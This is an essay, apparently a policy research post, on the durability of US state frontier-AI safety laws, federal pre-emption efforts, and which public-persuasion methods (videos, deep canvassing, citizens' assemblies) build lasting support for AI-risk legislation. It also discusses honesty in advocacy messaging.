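|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Lost the audits in an earlier bill; later laws created registered auditors | Attorney general, protected whistleblowers, auditors |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Lower penalties, a revenue threshold and a new oversight office | The oversight office, a state research centre |
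| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Mostly January 2028 | Audits delayed by a year; no private lawsuits | Audit firms, attorney general |

Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill passed the California legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the second version, SB 53, left out the audits by outside firms that were in the first. Wiener expected the audits to return under a later governor.

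They partly came back within a year. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and require them to register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that companies still don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce their liability if their systems do harm. That gives companies a reason to pay for audits and auditors a reason to defend the system, which is close to Patashnik's conditions for lasting reform. Newsom also issued an executive order to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies. But he leaves office in January 2027, and a new governor can withdraw an order far more easily than repeal a law.

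California's government also has a strong reason to protect AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face. He relied on general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, which would remain in force without SB 53.

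**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on companies releasing systems that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Other changes made the law stronger. It now covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, instead of more than 100.

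Accounts differ on what happened to the audits. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists an annual outside audit among the original requirements. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit when a company first becomes large enough. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* does not list a mandatory audit among the main duties in the final law.

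The change that helped durability most was probably the creation of an office called DIGIT in the state's financial regulator. Companies must register with it and report incidents within 72 hours. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) notes that members of the public can also report suspected incidents. Large developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from systems they use internally, which approval before release would miss. The state has set up a centre at Binghamton University to review companies' safety plans, with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

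If voters forget about AI, the people in these offices will still have jobs that depend on the law, and they will notice if a company stops reporting. But they could grow too friendly with the few companies they supervise, or lose their budget. A computing threshold can also become ineffective without any vote if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

Illinois's SB 315 had the easiest passage. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Wide margins don't reliably predict whether a law will last. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, by votes of 328–72 in the House and 86–11 in the Senate. It repealed most of the expansion the next year because many retirees objected to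 paying for it.

Illinois was the first state to require annual outside audits, which will create paying work for audit firms. The House sponsor told colleagues that small specialist companies and large accounting firms already offer such audits. TechNet, a trade group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without a national standard. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* shows that the audits and most other duties begin only in January 2028, so hardly anyone will earn a living from the audits before then.

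Colorado's experience shows the danger of long delays in starting a law. The state passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 but postponed its start, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that the new law dropped many important testing and safety requirements. The original law had opponents from the day it passed, but nobody had yet built a business or government office that depended on it.

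Company support may not last either. At the end of September 2026, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favoured self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A company can support a state law when it expects several stricter ones, then prefer a weak federal law once one becomes possible.

The three state laws reinforce one another to some extent, because if one state repealed its law, a company would still have to prepare most of the same documents for the other two. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states together make up about 40% of the American AI market, although they have only a fifth of the population. However, a federal law could override all three state laws at once.

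### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can *pre-empt* state laws, which means replacing or blocking them with a federal one. After the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium in July 2025, supporters of pre-emption tried other methods:

- **11 December 2025:** Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.
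- **20 March 2026:** The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Its plan would leave alone their general laws on fraud and child protection and their control over where data centres go, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).
- **4 June:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the largest developers every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.
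- **1 July:** The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override state AI laws that conflict with them.
- **23 July:** Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar new state duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which are the core of all three frontier laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, as of late November, the administration's efforts consisted of an order, a framework and a proposed statement, none of which was a statute. EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws without Congress.

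Federal pressure has affected state AI legislation. Colorado rewrote its law while the Justice Department was suing. In February, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate, calling a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia "unfixable". The bill died after clearing a House committee without dissent. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). He plans to bring the bill back, so the administration may have only delayed it.

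The midterms changed the terms of the dispute. Democrats won both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act with floor pre-emption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave stricter ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

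A federal floor would be much safer for the state laws, but someone would have to decide which ones count as stricter. Suppose the federal law required companies to report incidents within 72 hours but did not require audits. California's 15-day reporting deadline would be less strict than the federal one, while Illinois's annual audit requirement would be stricter. New York has the same 72-hour deadline but also requires quarterly reports on internal systems. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws clause by clause or as a whole. In *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Broadband Breakfast asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now.

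The argument was still unsettled on 1 December, when Fiefia debated the trade group's head, Matt Schruers, and EPIC's Alan Butler (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers wanted one standard for all fifty states, and Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia attacked the proposed three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. So even a Republican defender of state power might eventually give up the part of these laws that deals with loss of control if Congress offered a serious replacement.

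Neither party has the Senate votes to settle preemption alone, and the state laws stand while they disagree. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in May, in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because the number of different state laws is growing. Patashnik's account suggests that delay will also make preemption harder because, by 2028, New York's regulators will have had a year of reports to defend and Illinois's auditors will have begun billing for their work, which would give both groups a stake in keeping the laws.

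## Persuading many people lightly or fewer people thoroughly

Regulators and auditors may one day defend the state AI laws without much help from voters. A campaign for a federal law has no such defenders yet, so it needs public support, and it has a limited budget for winning it. For the same money, the campaign could show a short video to millions of people or pay for long conversations with a few thousand.

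### A model of lasting support

The number of people who will still be doing something for a cause later on is roughly

S = N × p × r × a

where *N* is the number of people a campaign reaches, *p* is the share it persuades, *r* is the share of those who are still persuaded later, and *a* is the share of those who act, for example by phoning a senator or changing their vote.

Suppose a group has $1 million. A video costs 50 cents per viewer, and a doorstep conversation costs $50, including training and travel. These figures and those in the table are invented.

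| | Video | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Share persuaded | 2% | 10% |
| Share of those still persuaded after a year | 10% | 60% |
| Share of those who act | 2% | 10% |
| Lasting active supporters | 80 | 120 |

The conversations are more cost-effective because each one produces 150 times as much lasting active support as a viewing of the video and costs only 100 times as much. If a conversation cost more than $75, the video would be more cost-effective. The video is also the better choice if the group only needs people to agree in polls. In that case *a* doesn't matter, and after a year 4,000 supporters remain from the video and 1,200 from the conversations.

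The result also depends on when the group needs the support. If supporters keep lapsing at the same yearly rate, the numbers change like this:

| When the group needs support | Still persuaded by video | Still persuaded by conversation | Active after video | Active after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 40,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 200 |
| After one year | 4,000 | 1,200 | 80 | 120 |
| After two years | 400 | 720 | 8 | 72 |
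| After three years | 40 | 432 | 1 | 43 |

A group that wants to block a bill next month should buy the video. The group needs many people to object at once, even if they have only a vague idea why or forget about the bill by the following year.

Passing a law usually takes longer, and after a year the two methods give similar results. The model also has a serious weakness here because it treats all supporters alike. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 100 active supporters in a state with an undecided senator may help more than thousands in California. Supporters also have to stay with the group while it gives up parts of the bill in negotiations.

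Conversations look much better for defending a technical rule over three years, but even 43 active citizens might not help, since few of them would notice if the rule changed. A few specialists who read the regulator's notices would be more useful, as specialists were for the ozone treaty, if some of the public still listened to them.

### What short messages achieve

No published study appears to have measured all four parts of this model for AI risk, but research on climate change suggests that a campaign of short messages can raise *p* without raising *a*. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* compared ten well-known messages in a sample of 13,000 Americans. Some of them changed people's attitudes, but none reliably increased donations to environmental causes. The message that changed attitudes most, which was about scientific consensus,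 reduced donations.

Showing the video again may not do much for *r* either. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people for up to ten weeks after they saw either one or three messages about climate change. Repetition helped "only in the short term", according to the paper's full title.

Climate Advocacy Lab reviewed 76 tests of climate persuasion and found that campaigns changed people's beliefs more easily than their support for policies. An AI campaign could likewise convince people that the danger is real without gaining many supporters for a law.

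### What a ten-minute conversation achieves

The best evidence on longer conversations comes from *deep canvassing*, in which canvassers listen without judging and swap personal stories with the people they want to persuade. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami, after the county had passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Canvassers spoke with 501 voters at their doors, some about transgender people for around ten minutes and the rest about recycling. They asked voters in the first group to describe a time when others had judged them for being different.

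Those voters became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0-to-100 scale, relative to the recycling group, and the change lasted at least three months. They also supported the law more, though only when the survey explained what "transgender" meant. An attack advertisement reduced support in both groups, but the gap between them remained. The conversations still had an effect three months later, by which time the advertisement's had worn off.

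Later trials found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with the Miami result for comparison.

| Conversation | Average length | Effect | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | About 10 minutes | 0.16 | 3 months |
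| Immigration, with stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Immigration, with arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02, possibly zero | About 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, with personal stories and a video | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, with a video story only | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 | 1 month |

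An effect of 0.08 would move someone from the 50th percentile of public opinion to about the 53rd. On immigration, the share of welcoming policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by about two points, which could have been chance. These averages include people who opened the door but refused to talk, so the effect on those who did talk was somewhat larger.

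The invented example assumed that 6% of people who had a conversation would be persuaded and stay persuaded for a year. If the true figure were 4%, the conversations would produce 80 active supporters, the same as the video. At 2% they would produce 40. The effects of deep canvassing do seem to last, but it persuades so few people that it needs to be cheap, or to produce unusually active supporters, to beat a good advertisement.

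This kind of canvassing takes a lot of labour. The groups in the immigration experiment spent about two months preparing, and canvassers then reached only 30% of the people on their lists. Across the three experiments, each canvasser spoke to about 30 voters, including those who got a short chat on another topic. At that rate, reaching a million people would take more than 33,000 canvassers.

Arguments without stories had no detectable effect, which is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to teach the public about AI risk. Those conversations were also shorter, but in the transgender experiment a longer conversation worked no better than a shorter one. So deep canvassing can make opinions last without giving people a better understanding of the arguments behind them.

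It is also unclear what story a canvasser would tell about extinction. A later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. Nobody has experienced extinction by AI. A canvasser could talk about a laid-off translator or a child harmed by a chatbot, but that would be deep canvassing about everyday harms rather than extinction.

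Environmental campaigners have tried the method on a question closer to AI policy. Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* reports a 40% increase from a campaign in Trail, a Canadian town where many people depend on a smelter for work. The figure comes from the campaign itself and is far larger than any in the randomised trials, so it probably measures something different.

AI could make deep canvassing much cheaper. In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, 1,108 American adults talked to a chatbot about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reports that 30–40% of the initial effects remained after five weeks, which would be about as large as the effect of the phone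 calls after a month. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and Denise might close the window as soon as a campaign's chatbot appeared. The AI industry could also use the same method to persuade her of the opposite view.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly brings together a random sample of people to question experts and agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll also surveys participants before and after their discussions. Both give people far more time to understand an argument than a canvasser can.

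One of the best tests of whether the effects last is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. About a year later, the participants' voting intentions still differed from those of a control group. James Fishkin and colleagues attributed the difference to greater political engagement. This suggests that deliberation can raise *a* as well as *r*, although AI was not on the agenda.

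Deliberations about AI have mostly covered questions other than loss of control. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta gathered 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Most participants would let chatbots seem human as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends writing recommendations on AI for the European Union. No published deliberation appears to have tested how well a random sample understood the loss-of-control argument, or what they thought of it a year later. Such a study would be among the most useful a donor could fund.

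Even a very successful assembly would persuade only a few hundred participants, so most of its value would come from influencing everyone else. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends discussing abortion and recommended a more liberal law. About two-thirds of voters supported the change in a 2018 referendum. Opinion was already moving that way, so the assembly may not have caused the result, but it shows how a few people could study a question thoroughly and then provide a cue for millions. Denise might trust a bus driver who had spent three weekends on AI more than a senator or a company executive.

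### Everyday harms or extinction

A campaign also has to choose its issues. Jobs and children are an obvious choice because they did best in the Seismic Foundation's test of messages. The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* makes a case for data centres as an issue that could unite Republican and Democratic areas, and rural and urban ones.

themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, gives the most ambitious argument for this approach. The essay's author advises Guardrails Alliance and managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York. Any law that greatly reduces the risk of extinction will also reduce the AI companies' profits, the essay argues, so safety advocates face the same opponents as unions and populists do. It also treats harms such as job loss as damage to society's ability to withstand a catastrophe.

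The main objection is that supporters who join because they worry about jobs or bills may not care about loss of control. Understanding AI notes that people who stop a data centre in their own neighbourhood may not stay engaged with larger questions about AI. A law can also cost AI companies a lot of money without making their systems safer, as a tax on their profits would. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* warns against "poisoned wins" from alliances with groups such as environmentalists who oppose data centres. If such a law proved unpopular, its opponents could blame the safety movement and cite the law when arguing against the movement's next proposal.

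Stating the extinction argument plainly has worked better than the message test would predict. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi writes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* persuaded Greg Casar, who proposed September's bill with Sanders. Nate Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress that month, and about six came by with urgent questions. The book was written for a mass audience, but its most valuable effect may have been persuading one legislator.

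Ordinary voters still had other priorities. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in a week that September as in the whole previous year, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. The summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation also account for much of the rise.

### One movement, many groups or a few experts

Supporters of a broad movement argue that safety advocates can't win alone. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that the cause would never match the industry's money and influence without allying with other constituencies. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants an "army of surrogates", meaning ordinary people who talk about AI in their own communities. He thinks campaigners need to persuade people that they can make a difference more than that superintelligence is bad. In the model's terms, he wants to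 raise *a*, which the climate messages failed to do.

A broad movement may drift towards other aims, and one person's mistake can damage everyone in it. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

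Leicht prefers separate, narrow organisations, each of which can credibly speak for one group, such as artists or workers. He takes as his model Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Keeping the organisations separate would also limit the harm that a scandal at one does to the others. In an interview published by Qureshi, Encode's founder was proud of the AI laws in California and New York, but thought they were mainly valuable for building the states' capacity to regulate. This focus on capacity suits the work of defending a technical rule over a long period, which is what mass campaigns do worst.

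Narrow groups still need somebody to hold them together. A child-safety group that gets its own law has little reason to stay for a fight about licences, as in the example of the four bills. Donors could keep the groups aligned by funding all of them, but then the groups would look less independent.

Expert advocacy needs hardly any public support. In Leicht's account, repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates led Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to set up the AI Safety Institute and host an international summit in 2023. The institute has outlasted his government. Thoroughly persuading a few powerful people can therefore have lasting results at a tiny fraction of the cost of a mass campaign.

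Leicht doubts that experts can still persuade politicians as easily as they did in 2023. Politicians knew then that they didn't understand AI, and they welcomed explanations. Now they think they understand it, and their aides can quickly find out which side an expert took in earlier fights. As long as AI is a low priority for voters, politicians also lose little by ignoring the experts. Experts may be the best people to write and oversee a technical rule, but they probably need public pressure to get it passed.

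### The charge of manufactured support

Leicht warned in 2025 that a funded movement could make real public support look fake. Politicians care about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, and protesters recruited by donors are a much weaker sign.

Suppose a flood of phone calls is 80% likely if voters are angry about AI and 10% likely if they aren't. A senator who initially saw a 50% chance that voters were angry should be about 89% sure once the calls arrive. Now suppose a funded group also has a 60% chance of producing such a flood on its own, whether or not voters are angry. The calls should then raise the senator's estimate only to about 59%. These invented numbers illustrate how such a group could make calls weaker evidence of real anger, even when it had no part in them.

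The accusation did become common in 2026. In March, The Dossier reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated Humans First without publicizing their jobs there, and that the center had received more than $12 million from a funder backed by the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz. In April, Humans First dropped its cross-party approach to focus on conservatives, and its progressive staff left to form their own group. The Dossier took this as proof that it was right. But the split also fits Leicht's advice to build narrower groups, so it is weak evidence that the members' concerns were fake.

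After Coxon resigned, the charge spread further. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked after the resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had links to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though some had no known industry ties. Johnston found the accounts by searching for these attacks, so the analysis does not show how many people believed them.

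The charge is partly true, since safety groups do have wealthy backers, as Johnston accepts, and some of those backers are anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs, while listing "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. But Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, says that grassroots groups are badly short of money. Gates founded one of these groups and was appealing for donations, but the appeal should have been unnecessary if big donors had bought the movement.

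The evidence that public concern itself is manufactured is much weaker. Most of the rise in concern that Pew measured came before Humans First or the AI super PACs existed. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures in November, and although advertising can influence such votes, a few hundred paid activists could not stage the results of a secret ballot.

The charge also didn't stop politicians from paying attention, at least among Democrats, who made up most of the lawmakers rushing to learn about AI in September. It may have worked better on Republicans, since the White House repeated a post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nobody has measured how many lawmakers discounted their constituents' calls because of it. Leicht was right that the charge would come and that funding would make it easier to believe, but the damage in 2026 seems to have been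 smaller than he feared. Safety groups could reduce the damage further by naming their donors.

### Winning support with electricity bills

Suppose a campaigner who fears that AI could cause human extinction knocks on Denise's door and tells her only that a data centre would raise her electricity bill. Denise signs a petition against it. If the campaigner believes the claim about her bill, everything she heard was honest. People in politics routinely give the reasons that matter to their listeners, and Denise can benefit from the result without sharing the campaigner's motives.

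It would be dishonest for a campaigner to give Denise reasons they think are false, even for a good cause. Understanding AI says that some safety advocates believe, correctly in its view, that opponents greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use. An advocate who believes this would be lying if they told her that the data centre will drain her town's supply.

Hiding the main motive is a harder case. It does little harm while Denise and the campaigner want the same thing, but their interests could diverge. Suppose the developer offers to pay for all the extra electricity. Denise should probably accept, while the campaigner would want her to keep fighting, because the data centre would still speed up AI. If she asks the campaigner for advice, she needs to know what the campaigner cares about most. She also needs to know this if the group uses her signature to claim support for a ban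 on superintelligence.

Advertising can also mislead by omission. Leicht reports that the safety group's advertisements against Representative Trahan's draft bill left out the bill's benefits for safety. If so, viewers who cared about advanced AI could not have learned from them that the bill involved a tradeoff.

Some campaigners talk about everyday harms and are still open about their motives. Sherman says publicly that extinction is his main concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Humans in Control, which Gates founded, says that AI should help people instead of replacing them, but also states that its ultimate goal is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a veteran of economic and climate campaigns, calls for a movement that engages everyone, but opposes pretending to share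 people's politics to engage them.

Being open might lose a few signatures, but the canvassing evidence suggests that it doesn't have to ruin a conversation. The Miami canvassers told voters at the start that they volunteered for SAVE, a gay and transgender rights group, and they still changed people's minds in ways that lasted for months. A campaigner could tell Denise, "I'm mostly worried about losing control of AI, but I also think this data centre will raise your bill," and let her decide how much the first concern matters.
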